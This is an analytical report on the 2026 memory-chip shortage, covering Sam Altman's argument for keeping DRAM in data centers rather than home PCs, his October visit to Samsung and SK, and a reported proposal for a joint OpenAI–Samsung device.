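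TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that major cloud companies would raise capital spending by another 50% in 2027. If their 2025 spending was 100, their total would rise from 198 in 2026 to 297 in 2027, and their memory spending from 93 to 202. Spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. This drop is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's later forecast of a 54% increase in AI chip shipments, so memory's 68% share of spending may be too high. But even a somewhat smaller memory bill would leave the cloud companies with less money for other equipment, or force them to borrow more.

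By late October, Samsung also had less reason to trade scarce HBM for processor orders from OpenAI. According to 권, Samsung expected demand for its 8-nanometer and smaller processes to exceed capacity and the number of its 2-nanometer projects to more than double in 2026.

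## 29 October 2026: Altman's case for keeping memory in data centers

On 29 October, the day Samsung reported its results, John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, published an interview with Altman on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) covered software security, mathematics and, for about twelve minutes, computing capacity. Altman argued that scarce DRAM was more useful in data centers than in people's own computers, and this argument drew far more attention than the rest of the interview.

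### What Altman said

Altman made the remark about 29 minutes in, while discussing open-source models that people can run on their own computers (local inference), according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*. He was responding to the assumption that people will be able to use AI on PCs they already own or want to build.

In a passage reprinted in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* (Holwerda, 2026), Altman said that "from a global allocation perspective" it was "quite terrible" for everybody to have "a bunch of the world's limited supply of DRAM" in their own computers and use it 5% of the time. When memory is this scarce, he said, "you want maximum utilization in the cloud". He was surprised that many people have the opposite intuition.

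EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) pointed out that Altman did not explain how he measured the 5%. Five percent of a week is 8.4 hours, a believable amount of use for a home PC, but someone who works at a computer for 40 hours a week uses it 24% of the time.

For local AI alone, 5% may be too high. Someone who asks a model 30 questions a day and waits half a minute for each answer uses it for 15 minutes, or about 1% of the day. But a PC that is switched on also fills much of its spare memory with recently used files. The result depends heavily on what counts as use, so the 5% is best treated as an illustration.

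### Why sharing saves memory

Altman's argument depends on the supply of DRAM being fixed for now, so that a gigabyte that goes into a home PC is one that a data center can't have. If a data center can serve more people with that gigabyte, moving memory from PCs to data centers increases the total amount of AI that people can use.

Data centers can serve more people with the same amount of memory partly because users can share a model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 60 gigabytes, about the size of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and each user's context takes up 1 gigabyte. If 64 people run the model on their own machines, each machine needs 61 gigabytes, for a total of 3,904. A data center needs 124 gigabytes to hold one copy of the weights and all 64 contexts, about a thirtieth as much.

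For N users, weights of size W and contexts of size C, the home machines need N × (W + C) of memory and the data center needs W + N × C. As the number of users grows, the ratio of the first total to the second approaches 1 + W/C, which is 61 in this example. Sharing therefore saves the largest share of memory when the weights are large relative to the contexts.

This saving does not depend on the 5%, because 124 gigabytes is enough for all 64 people to use the model at once. Idle time saves memory separately. If each person is active 5% of the time, at random moments, about three are active on average and hardly ever more than ten. The 64 people could therefore take turns on ten separate machines with 610 gigabytes in total. A data center with shared weights and room for ten contexts would need only 70 gigabytes.

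Data centers are also faster. A PC with two common DDR5 modules can read about 100 gigabytes per second, so it needs 0.6 seconds to read 61 gigabytes and can generate fewer than two tokens per second. A Rubin accelerator could read the full 124 gigabytes in under 6 milliseconds and generate about 177 tokens per second for each of the 64 users. Many open models, including gpt-oss-120b, use only a small part of their weights for each token, so a PC can run them much faster than this.

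### What the example leaves out

The size of the saving depends on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Assumptions for 64 users | Home machines | Data center | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GB of weights, 1 GB per context | 3,904 GB | 124 GB | 31 |
| The data center keeps a spare copy of the weights | 3,904 GB | 184 GB | 21 |
| Each HBM gigabyte counts as three of DDR5 | 3,904 GB | 372 GB | 10 |
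| Each context takes up 30 GB | 5,760 GB | 1,980 GB | 2.9 |
| Home users choose a 4 GB model | 320 GB | 124 GB | 2.6 |

An operator needs spare copies in case equipment fails, and often keeps others in several regions to answer quickly. It also needs enough memory for the busiest hour. People in the same country tend to work at the same time, so a service sized for a mid-morning peak has idle memory at night unless customers on other continents or overnight jobs can use it.

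The kind of memory affects the comparison more than the spare copies do. At Micron's ratio of 3 to 1, the data center's 124 gigabytes of HBM take as many wafers as 372 gigabytes of DDR5 in home PCs. Adding low-power DRAM for the CPUs, in the proportions of a Vera Rubin rack, brings the data center's total to the equivalent of about 695 gigabytes of DDR5 and reduces the ratio of home to data center memory to between five and six.

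Long contexts weaken the argument for keeping memory in data centers because users cannot share them. A novel-length conversation with Llama 3.1 70B needs just over 30 gigabytes of memory, so the ratio of 2.9 is realistic for people who work with very long documents.

Altman's argument is weakest for small local models. If home users choose a model with 4 gigabytes of weights, together they need 320 gigabytes of DDR5. The data center running the larger model needs HBM that takes as much silicon as 372 gigabytes of DDR5, which is more than the home machines need. The larger model would give better answers, but the small one may be good enough for simple tasks such as correcting a letter. Many PCs already have 5 gigabytes free, so they would need no additional memory for local AI.

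Data centers do not reach full utilization either. In mid-2026, US cloud companies had memory in storage while they waited for CPUs, and that memory was used even less than the chips in home PCs.

### Objections to the argument

Data centers can't use the memory that people already own on any useful scale, because desktop modules don't fit most servers and finished DDR5 chips can't become HBM. Telling PC owners that their memory is idle therefore doesn't ease the shortage. But Altman was talking about how to allocate a limited supply, and his argument still applies to chips that haven't been made yet.

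PC owners also use memory for games, video editing, web browsers and other programs, and moving their AI work to a data center does not free the memory those programs need. The fairest version of Altman's argument therefore covers only the memory people buy specifically for AI. If someone buys 96 gigabytes instead of 32 to run a large model, only the additional 64 count. Altman spoke more broadly of everybody's computers and did not separate AI from other uses.

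Local inference has benefits that a calculation of gigabytes doesn't include. A user's documents can stay on the computer, and the model works without an internet connection or a subscription. Cloud companies can promise not to keep customers' data, which will be enough for many people, but customers still have to trust them.

Cloud services can also fail. Earlier in the same interview, Altman recalled a Codex outage that made people at the company wonder what would happen if they could no longer write code without it. A data center operator can reduce this risk with spare equipment, but that uses some of the memory that sharing saves. For someone who needs AI during an outage, memory at home can be worth having even if it usually sits idle.

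OpenAI would also gain if people accepted Altman's conclusion. It sells access to models in data centers, where it was short of capacity, and free models on home computers compete with its subscriptions. That is a good reason to distrust the 5% figure, which nobody else can check. The arithmetic could still be right, and any cloud company or independent engineer could make the same calculation.

The remark is only weak support for Burch's suggestion that OpenAI wants to buy up memory so that people can't run AI cheaply at home. Altman's argument about efficient use would make sense whether or not OpenAI had such a plan, and OpenAI has released open models for local use.

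### Why producers hesitate to build

The case for sharing is strongest during a shortage, so more production would weaken it. Past gluts had already made memory makers wary of adding capacity. In November, Altman gave them another reason for caution by warning that chip manufacturers were counting demand for AI chips twice (Amprazis, 2026, *Sam Altman: Υπολογίζεται διπλά η ζήτηση για AI chips*).

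Chip suppliers can easily count the same demand twice when several companies prepare for the same data center. Suppose OpenAI needs 100 units of HBM and asks SK hynix for them directly. A cloud partner that plans to rent computers to OpenAI orders accelerators from Nvidia for the same work, and Nvidia asks SK hynix for another 100 units. SK hynix then sees demand for 200, although OpenAI will use only 100. If SK hynix builds a factory to supply all 200, half the capacity may have no customer.

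OpenAI is particularly likely to cause this kind of confusion because it seeks memory both directly and through its suppliers. Deposits help producers identify the real orders, since few customers will pay twice for the same chips. Even with deposits, OpenAI could scale back its plans before a new factory opens.

Altman's warning also works against his wish for more memory, because a producer that believes him will expect lower demand and may build less. The warning could still help OpenAI in negotiations, since a seller who doubts that other customers will buy everything they have ordered has less reason to hold out for a high price.

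### The backlash and Altman's reply

The podcast remark angered many PC owners, who had paid sharply higher prices for memory for a year. TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* reported on 31 October that consumers online had reacted badly to it. Holwerda joked about installing a 32-bit operating system on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of RAM. Without a special extension, such a system can use at most 4 gigabytes, leaving at least 60 unused. A programmer wrote a tool that emails Altman about the unused RAM in a person's PC.

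Some of the coverage made the remark sound more personal than it was. Moon (2026), in *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM*, summarized it as a complaint about people who barely use their memory, and did not mention local AI in the headline or summary. EconoTimes instead presented it as advice to cloud operators to use their memory more fully. Altman's words support parts of both accounts. He was discussing local AI, but he did call it "quite terrible" for people to have the memory in their computers.

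*'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI business, joined in the mockery. The article's summary read "For once, Musk is right", but Musk's business also fills large data centers with memory, which adds to the same shortage.

Altman had told Collison that the AI industry had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's potential downsides were worth it. The memory shortage was one of the few downsides PC owners could measure in dollars, but he had discussed it only in terms of efficiency.

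In early November, Altman replied on X, "I actually do want the world to have tons of memory". He added that people should be able to put as much as they wanted in their computers. This is compatible with his original argument, which was about how to use a limited supply, but it shifted the emphasis from moving memory out of homes to making more of it for everyone.

Altman returned to the subject in a conversation with the news outlet Semafor, GamesRadar+ reported on 17 November in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists*. He called home tinkering "great" and said people had misinterpreted him, although there was "a true part" to his original comment. He still thought the best use of memory during a shortage was to share it and keep it in constant use. But he acknowledged that people might value running AI at home, and that making the best use of a limited supply was perhaps not the right basis for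 the decision.

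## 30 and 31 October 2026: the visit to Samsung and SK

Altman landed in South Korea on the evening of Friday 30 October 2026, a day after the podcast came out, and left on Saturday afternoon. He spoke to about 50 Samsung executives at a company training center in Yongin and had lunch in Seoul with SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won. Samsung released a statement and photographs of the Yongin session. News of the lunch came from unnamed people in the industry, and neither OpenAI nor SK disclosed what the two men discussed.

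### Which meeting came first

Jie calls the trip a surprise visit and puts the Samsung session before lunch. But 박 (2026) reports in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화*, an article in the Korean technology paper ETNews, that the SK lunch was Altman's first appointment. According to the headline of 전 (2026), *짧은 방한에도 최태원 먼저 만난 올트먼...하이닉스·SKT 경영진도 한자리에*, Altman met Chey first despite the short trip, but the article itself doesn't give the order of the meetings.

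The times fit Jie's version better. *삼성, 챗GPT 샘 올트먼과 'AI 혁신' 간담회…전사 AX 추진 가속* (황, 2026), published by the news agency News1 at 14:02 on Saturday, reported that Samsung had held its session. Yongin is roughly an hour's drive from central Seoul, so if Altman had eaten in Seoul at noon and left at one, he would only just have arrived. Companies often hand out press releases in advance, so the timestamp is not proof. But TechRadar, citing The Herald Business, reports that Altman also left the country that afternoon, and a session in Yongin after lunch would have left him little time to reach an airport. He probably went to Yongin in the morning and to Seoul afterwards.

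The reports also differ on where the lunch took place. ETNews's first report, *최태원 SK그룹 회장, 샘 올트먼과 오찬 회동…AI 협력 논의* (전, 2026), gives only an undisclosed location in Seoul. *OpenAI CEO's Codex keyboard gift to Samsung presidents draws attention* (Nam, 2026) places it at SK's headquarters. Chey and Altman signed their 2025 agreements there, so Nam may have confused the two meetings.

The Yongin meeting took place on Saturday, October 31, the date Samsung gave. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* gives the date as "Saturday, October 30", but October 30 was a Friday.

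### Who took part

Samsung brought together its 사장단 (sajangdan), the presidents who run the group's companies and main divisions. They came from Samsung's finance and biotechnology companies as well as from electronics. Korean reports put the number at 50-odd, which is why some English articles give "about 50" and others "more than 50".

Jun Young-hyun, the vice chairman who runs Samsung's chip division, attended, according to a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS cited by TechRadar. So did Song Yong-ho, who heads the division's AI Center. Samsung's executive chairman, Jay Y. Lee, had visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in July, but 박 (2026), in *삼성 사장단 50명 만난 샘 올트먼…이재용의 'AI 경영' 속도*, does not list him among the participants, though the headline credits him with the AI drive.

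Four OpenAI executives traveled with Altman, and ETNews names them:

- Richard Ho, vice president of hardware
- Arvind KC, chief people officer
- Kiran Mani, head of the Asia-Pacific region and Japan
- Andreas Hartl, vice president of sales for the same region

According to *최태원 SK 회장, 샘 올트먼과 오찬…AI 협력 확대 주목* (권, 2026), Chey brought executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom to the SK lunch. It is unclear which of the four OpenAI executives joined them.

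### A day of AI training

The theme at Yongin was "The next 10 years AI will change: a company's choice". Before Altman spoke, the Samsung executives spent part of the day learning to use generative AI. They practiced turning scattered management documents into a personal "knowledge store" that an AI model could search, and using it to make decisions. Executives from different Samsung companies also compared how their businesses used AI.

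It was their second intensive course in 2026. The first was in June, when Samsung began a program to bring AI into research, production, marketing and support work. Samsung then extended the training to about 2,300 executives and planned to finish training all its employees by February 2027. Each of the main companies also set up its own AI team.

Altman's part was a "fireside chat" rather than a lecture, according to Nam. He and the executives talked about where AI was heading, which new markets it might create and how it would change the way companies make decisions and organize themselves. Altman told them that adopting AI would give Samsung a lasting advantage only if the company used it to work faster than its competitors and make better products. He also said he hoped to deepen OpenAI's cooperation with Samsung, Jie reports.

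Altman gave the executives Codex Micro keypads, which OpenAI sells for $230. The keypad controls the Codex agent. It has 13 keys, including one for talking to the agent, and a dial that sets how much the agent reasons before answering. Lights show whether the agent is thinking or carrying out a task. OpenAI developed the keypad with the keyboard maker Work Louder, and it was the first hardware sold under the OpenAI brand. Altman said people who can talk to a computer may no longer need a full keyboard. OpenAI released a photograph of him handing a keypad to Song.

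### The record of the questions and answers

Samsung's statement gave only the general topics. On 11 November, the Korean business paper Financial News published some of Altman's answers to the executives' questions, in *샘 올트먼 "삼성과 포스트 스마트폰 만들고 싶다"* (2026). The paper said it had obtained the record exclusively, but it did not name its source or print the whole record. It printed Altman's answers in Korean, so the English versions here and elsewhere are translations and may not match his exact words.

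The article also makes at least one doubtful claim, that Altman visited Korea repeatedly in 2026. ETNews describes the October trip as his first in a year, and he had postponed the one planned for June. That mistake concerns background, not the record itself. The record is more believable because the quoted advice agrees with what Samsung and OpenAI had already made public.

Altman's answers about future devices drew the most attention, but he also told the executives to "go all in" on AI. He said OpenAI had brought AI into all its work three months earlier. Employees entered their priorities, and the AI gathered the context and handled the tasks. When someone asked for more staff, he said, Codex now asked them to prove that it could not do the job itself. He also thought AI had become capable of business judgment.

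Altman warned that a company not built around AI would be unable to compete in three to five years. He said that in the shift to mobile, the companies that moved first survived, while most that came a year or two late were pushed aside. Samsung's history doesn't fit that rule well. It launched its first Galaxy phone in 2009, two years after the iPhone, and by 2012 was the world's largest smartphone maker. Nokia and BlackBerry sold smartphones before Apple did and lost nearly all of their market. Having the right product helped more than being early, which is closer to Altman's other point about using AI to make better products.

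### Could AI make a company 100 times as productive?

Altman argued for committing fully to AI. He told the executives that productivity rises twofold or threefold if AI only assists employees, but that the gain can reach 100-fold if AI runs a whole process from start to finish. He offered no measurements in the published answers. He was more cautious when he said a company should find out whether AI could do a process 100 times faster and at a low price.

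The difference between the two figures comes down to how much human time remains. If AI removes a share *p* of the human time in a task, each hour of work produces 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as much as before. For a task that used to take eight hours:

| Human time that remains | Share removed | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 67% | 3 times |
| 48 minutes | 90% | 10 times |
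| 5 minutes | 99% | about 100 times |

Altman's lower figures are therefore plausible for an employee who hands over half to two thirds of a task. His higher figure leaves the employee five minutes to explain the task, check the result and correct any mistakes. If checking alone takes half an hour, the gain is at most 16 times, however fast the AI works.

Some tasks can pass this test. Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer complaints and an employee needs a minute to sort each one, or about 167 hours in all. If AI sorts them and the employee spends an hour and 40 minutes checking a sample, the gain is 100-fold. Software is another good candidate when automatic tests can catch most errors.

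A company consists of many different processes, though, and the slow ones soon dominate. If a fifth of Samsung's work became 100 times as productive and the rest two and a half times, the total gain would be

1 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.8 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 3.1 times.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Even if the fifth took no time at all, the total would hardly change.

The price has to fall as well. At $50 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $400 in wages, so doing it for a hundredth of the cost means spending $4. Five minutes of an employee's time costs more than that, before the company pays anything for the AI.

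In October 2026, Samsung's factories could not make as much memory as customers wanted. Faster office work would not have fixed this, because a wafer needs weeks of processing however quickly managers make decisions. AI could help more modestly in the factories. In a twelve-layer HBM stack, raising the chance that each layer works from 99% to 99.5% increases the share of good stacks from about 89% to 94%. The same wafers would then produce about 6% more HBM, which would be very valuable in a sold-out year but far less than a hundredfold gain.

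OpenAI's own experience suggests the same kind of limit. If the whole company had become 100 times as productive, it would have done 25 years of work in the three months Altman described. During that time, it had to turn away ChatGPT subscribers because it lacked computing capacity, a shortage that faster employees could not fix quickly.

So 100 times is believable as an upper limit for certain tasks, and Altman did say "up to", but it is not a reasonable forecast for Samsung as a whole. Altman also had a commercial interest in the advice, because a company that hands whole processes to AI will buy far more of it than one that gives its staff an assistant.

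### The evidence for a seminar

Samsung presented the Yongin meeting as part of its leadership training, and most of the details support that. The executives trained on the same day, at the center where Samsung normally trains its managers. The heads of an insurance company or a drug manufacturer don't sell DRAM, so there would be little reason to invite them to a negotiation over it.

The lecture had also been planned earlier. Altman had meant to give one in June about the effects of AI and how to use it to change the workplace, according to The Korea Times. Samsung had since become one of OpenAI's largest business customers. Three of the four executives who came with Altman worked in personnel, regional management or sales, and the keypads were samples of a product for people who use Codex. These details are consistent with a visit to train and encourage a big customer.

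Altman could still have had other business on the visit, as he did in June. *Sam Altman in South Korea* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, said he was expected to address Samsung's employees and then discuss AI infrastructure and memory supply with its executives. He could have done the same in October, holding a seminar for 50 people and talking privately with one or two of them.

### The evidence for a search for memory

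According to TechRadar, Bloomberg described the visit as an effort to deepen cooperation on memory chips and AI infrastructure during a worsening shortage. Tom's Hardware went further in its headline, which said Altman was meeting Samsung "to secure more RAM", but it also relied on Bloomberg, so the two articles are not independent confirmation. On the day of the meeting, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with 50 Samsung executives to discuss AI* (Farooqui, 2026) had already described Altman as one of many customers "chasing after Samsung" for memory. Wang said the trip mattered because supplies were tightening and commitments to major AI customers were growing.

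These accounts are reasonable interpretations of OpenAI's needs, but its need for memory does not show what Altman discussed that Saturday.

The guest list is more useful, though some of the coverage reads too much into the presence of Jun, Samsung's chip chief. TechRadar asked why a training day would include him. Jun is one of the most senior people at Samsung, and a seminar for all its presidents would have included him whatever Altman wanted. Song's presence is also easy to explain, since his job is AI.

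The presence of Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, suggests that chips came up somewhere during the trip. OpenAI did not need him for a talk about management, and Samsung was reportedly supplying the HBM4 for the Jalapeño accelerator. But his presence does not show that OpenAI asked for more chips. He could have come to discuss deliveries Samsung had already planned, the memory for a later accelerator, or foundry work, or he could have come mainly for SK hynix.

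The earnings reports from SK hynix and Samsung probably didn't prompt Altman's visit, though he arrived two days after the first and one day after the second, when both companies had just told investors how little memory was left to buy. Samsung is unlikely to have arranged a meeting of 50 company presidents so quickly, and large customers knew about the shortage well before investors heard the details. Nothing connects the release of the podcast to the trip either.

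The lunch with SK is the best evidence that Altman came for more than a seminar. SK was not involved in Samsung's training program, and Chey had said in July that OpenAI was urging SK to supply it directly. SK hynix executives attended the lunch, so memory very likely came up, but every report that HBM was discussed is an inference. The Korea Times attributes the idea to "pundits", and 권 says only that the two sides may have reviewed their existing projects. SK Telecom executives also attended, which suggests another subject, the delayed data center in southwestern Korea, that could have taken up the whole lunch.

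### What the lack of a deal means

Neither Samsung nor SK announced a new supply agreement after the visit. According to a Korea Herald analysis cited by TechRadar, neither side confirmed talks about chip prices or investment commitments. 전 writes in Insight, a Korean news site, that it was not known whether the companies at the SK lunch had agreed on anything further.

This counts against the idea that Altman flew in to sign a contract, because in October 2025 the companies announced their agreements on the day they signed them. It is weaker evidence about whether he tried to get more memory. Purchasing teams work out volumes, prices and deposits over weeks or months, and a chief executive's visit may come at the start or in the middle of that process. Customers and suppliers also have good reasons to keep prices secret, particularly when the supplier is negotiating with the customer's competitors.

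Altman could secure little quickly, because both companies had already committed their HBM for 2027. He could realistically ask for ordinary DRAM, supply from 2028 onward, or a place in line if another customer dropped out. Knowing the people who decide would help in each case. An unnamed industry source told Jie that buyers have less flexibility in a shortage, so long-term relationships with Samsung and SK hynix matter more.

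On that reading, the seminar and the search for memory were compatible reasons for the visit. Samsung wanted its executives to hear from Altman, and OpenAI wanted the goodwill of a supplier that could choose among its customers. An hour or two of Altman's time was a small favor for OpenAI. TechRadar similarly calls a push for more RAM a reasonable but not certain explanation.

The evidence differs between the two stops, however. The published parts of the Yongin record contain management advice and talk of devices, but no request for memory. Financial News reports that an executive asked Altman about the biggest bottleneck to expanding AI, a question that could easily have led to memory, but it did not print his answer. He may well have said chips, since he had described a "very supply-constrained environment" on the podcast.

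## 11 November 2026: the report that Altman proposed a joint device to Samsung

At Yongin, Altman told Samsung's executives that he wanted to work closely with them on a joint device, according to answers Financial News published on 11 November 2026. The paper made this the main news of its article. OpenAI was already preparing its own hardware, reportedly with other manufacturers, and Samsung sells phones that would compete with some of it.

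### What Altman said about devices

One executive asked what kind of device would become people's AI companion. Altman said it would be the next version of the smartphone. He wanted AI, rather than apps, to manage a person's physical and digital life, acting before the person asks and interrupting as little as possible.

Such a device has to detect what is happening around its owner. Altman said the next generation would take in information from the physical world, which in practice means cameras and microphones. He added that society must manage the risks to privacy and the danger of relying on AI too much. The manufacturer also has a large part in managing these risks, because it decides what the device records and how long it keeps the recordings.

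Altman said AI glasses would be great for personal productivity but made him uncomfortable. He said technology seems to come between two people in a conversation when one of them is looking at something else. Some of his listeners may have disagreed, because Samsung has been developing glasses with Google since 2025. OpenAI was also considering glasses in February 2026, according to a report by The Information summarized in MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Altman's discomfort does not show that OpenAI has dropped the idea.

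The Financial News headline quotes Altman as wanting to make a "post-smartphone" with Samsung. In the article, he speaks of a joint device in one quotation and of the next version of the smartphone in another. He may have meant the same product both times, but the printed answers don't make this clear. They give no date, design or division of work for the joint device, and the paper did not print the question that prompted the remark. Altman could have been making a serious offer or just being friendly to his host.

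### An ally against Apple?

Financial News interpreted the proposal as a sign that Altman wanted Samsung's help against Apple's dominance. Altman does not mention Apple in any of the published answers.

OpenAI does have reasons to want such an ally. Apple sued it in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used former Apple employees to obtain confidential information about products, manufacturing and suppliers. OpenAI disputes this. *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in October a federal judge let Apple collect limited evidence earlier than usual. *Sam Altman (OpenAI) quiere que Samsung le ayude a crear el sucesor* (Miranda, 2026) also connects the proposal to the lawsuit.

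But Samsung's factories, shops and memory would be useful to OpenAI even if OpenAI were on good terms with Apple. Samsung competes with the iPhone but also sells Apple displays and memory for it, and its component businesses would not want to lose Apple as a customer.

Miranda also writes that Altman gave the executives clues about OpenAI's first product, a palm-sized speaker without a screen. Financial News mentions the speaker in its own background information and describes it only as the likely product. The published answers therefore don't confirm anything about it.

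### OpenAI's own hardware plans

Much of OpenAI's hardware team came from io Products, which Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, founded in 2024 with three former colleagues. In *A letter from Sam & Jony* (2025), Altman and Ive announced in May that io would merge with OpenAI, and confirmed in July that the merger was complete. Ive and his design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent but took on design work across OpenAI. The letter doesn't name a product. OpenAI paid an estimated $6.5 billion for io, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Finalizes Deal for Jony Ive's 'io' AI Hardware Company* (2025).

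The team had grown from about 55 people to more than 400 by July 2026, according to 雷科技's *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机！果链深度参与，苹果烙印满满？* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary citing Fortune. OpenAI's job advertisements say it is developing a new generation of AI consumer devices and seek specialists in cameras, operating systems and manufacturing, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称OpenAI进军手机市场 富士康旗下富智康集团获整机组装订单* (2026).

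According to most reports, the team's first product will probably be the speaker. Bloomberg described it in July 2026 as a portable device that would give ChatGPT a physical presence in the home, using cameras, sensors and personal data to offer help without waiting for a command. OpenAI planned to show it in 2026 and sell it in 2027, though the dates could change, according to *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026). *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it has a battery and parts that move on their own. Both articles and *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (Moon, 2026) rely on the same Bloomberg article, so they amount to one source. The Information had described a speaker with a camera five months earlier, which makes the basic idea more credible.

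雷科技 names Luxshare, a Chinese company that makes AirPods and iPhones for Apple, as the speaker's main manufacturer. In August, Luxshare's chief operating officer told investors that custom products for a foreign AI model company, which he did not name, would add noticeably to Luxshare's earnings in 2027.

On 19 November, 证券时报's *【独家】OpenAI进军手机领域 富士康旗下富智康集团获组装订单* (2026) reported that FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of the iPhone manufacturer Foxconn, had won an order to assemble an OpenAI phone. The newspaper cited supply-chain sources and did not know the phone's design, order size or production schedule. Another Chinese report put the launch in late 2027 or 2028. According to Keverenge, neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order.

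Earlier reports about the phone had named a different manufacturer, Luxshare. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, had identified it as OpenAI's exclusive partner, but it reportedly passed up the assembly work because it needed its resources elsewhere. Kuo also expected a custom MediaTek processor and shipments of up to 30 million phones across 2027 and 2028. In October, the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm said that some AI companies had started work on phones, according to *AI firms planning to launch phones to rival Apple, Samsung, and others* (Shaik, 2026).

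| Project | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of io | Letter from Altman and Ive | Confirmed, but the price is an estimate |
| Codex Micro keypad | OpenAI sells it | Confirmed |
| Screenless speaker | Unnamed sources in Bloomberg and The Information | Unconfirmed, expected in 2027 |
| Phone | Supply-chain reports and Kuo | Unconfirmed, expected in 2027 or 2028 |
| Smart lamp and glasses | The Information | Unconfirmed |
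| Joint device with Samsung | Altman's remark in Financial News | A proposal |

### Where a joint device could fit

The speaker is a poor match for a device meant to succeed the smartphone. To sell the speaker in 2027, OpenAI would also have to settle most of the design well before then, leaving a new partner little to contribute except parts.

The phone fits Altman's description much better. Keverenge explains that ChatGPT currently must work within the limits Apple and Google set for apps on their systems. On its own phone, OpenAI could decide what the AI may do in the background and which camera and microphone data it receives. The AI could then carry out a task without the user switching between apps.

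But the report about FIH appeared only 19 days after the Yongin meeting. Companies usually take months to choose an assembler, so OpenAI was probably already negotiating with Foxconn when Altman spoke to Samsung. Samsung could still supply the phone's display and memory, as it does for the iPhone. A device that OpenAI and Samsung design and sell together would more likely be a later product, or a replacement if the current plan fails.

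### What Samsung could gain or lose

Samsung makes displays, memory, camera sensors and processors, and has phone factories in several countries. A new phone maker would need years to build up Samsung's agreements with mobile operators and shops around the world. Samsung sells well over 200 million phones a year, while Kuo's optimistic estimate for OpenAI works out to 15 million.

Supplying parts would be the safest role for Samsung. OpenAI can buy displays and memory from other companies, so Samsung's refusal to sell them would not necessarily stop it from making a phone. Samsung already sells parts to Apple, its largest competitor in expensive phones.

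Putting its name on a joint device would be riskier for Samsung, because some buyers would otherwise have bought a Galaxy. Suppose Samsung earns $100 on each Galaxy and $40 on each joint device. If 30 of every 100 joint-device buyers would otherwise have bought a Galaxy, Samsung earns $4,000 from the joint device and loses $3,000 in Galaxy profits. At 40 buyers it breaks even, and above 40 it would earn more by staying out.

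Samsung also has to consider Google. Galaxy phones run Android, and many of their AI features use Google's Gemini models. TM Roh, who runs Samsung's device division, told Reuters in January 2026 that the company aimed to have Gemini-based features on 800 million mobile devices by the end of the year. A Google executive testified in 2025 that Google was paying Samsung to install the Gemini app. Samsung could put that income at risk by promoting a device built around ChatGPT.

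However, a second AI partner would strengthen Samsung's position when it negotiates with Google. In September 2025, a US judge ruled that Google could not demand exclusive distribution of the Gemini app, so Samsung has some freedom to work with both. Samsung could test demand by giving ChatGPT a larger role on an ordinary Galaxy, which would cost much less than developing a new device. But OpenAI would not get the control over the operating system that makes its own phone attractive.

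### What OpenAI could gain or lose

OpenAI has advanced models, and more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by October 2025. The company has sold little hardware beyond the Codex Micro keypad, but its staff have far more hardware experience. Tang Tan, its chief hardware officer, worked at Apple for about 25 years and led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch.

Besides designing a good device, a phone maker has to pass radio tests in each country, persuade mobile operators to sell the phone, keep spare parts and repair broken units. Samsung already does all this. With its help, OpenAI could reach more countries at launch and would lose less money if the product failed.

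In return, OpenAI would have to share control. Ive makes most of the final design decisions on its devices, according to 雷科技, and Samsung's designers and engineers would want a say in a product that carried their company's name. Samsung might insist on Android, which would leave OpenAI dependent on Google's system. Samsung would also learn about OpenAI's plans early enough to use similar ideas in its own phones, although a contract could limit this.

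The partnership would not remove the risk from Apple's lawsuit either. The lawsuit concerns information that OpenAI has allegedly already obtained, and changing manufacturers would not undo that.

### How much memory the device would need

The memory shortage affects phones directly, because even a phone that sends most AI work to a data center needs several gigabytes of DRAM for its operating system, apps and camera. A phone that runs a language model itself needs much more.

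A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, needs about 0.13 megabytes per token to store its context, so 32,000 tokens take up another 4 gigabytes. If the rest of the phone needs 8 gigabytes, the total is 16. Memory in a current high-end phone can deliver roughly 80 gigabytes per second, which is enough to generate about 20 tokens per second with a short context and 10 with a full one.

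An assistant that followed its owner through the day would soon run out of memory. Eight hours of speech at 150 words a minute come to 72,000 words, or about 96,000 tokens. Keeping them in context would take more than 12 gigabytes, not counting pictures. The device would have to summarize what it had heard, discard some of it or send it to a data center.

Phone makers negotiate memory prices privately, so the cost can only be estimated. If phone memory cost $3 per gigabyte in the third quarter of 2025 and its price rose as much as that of conventional DRAM overall, it cost about $16 per gigabyte a year later.

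| Design | DRAM | Cost at $3 per gigabyte | Cost at $16 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker that relies on a data center | 2 GB | $6 | $32 |
| Phone that relies on a data center | 8 GB | $24 | $128 |
| Phone with its own 8-billion-weight model | 16 GB | $48 | $256 |

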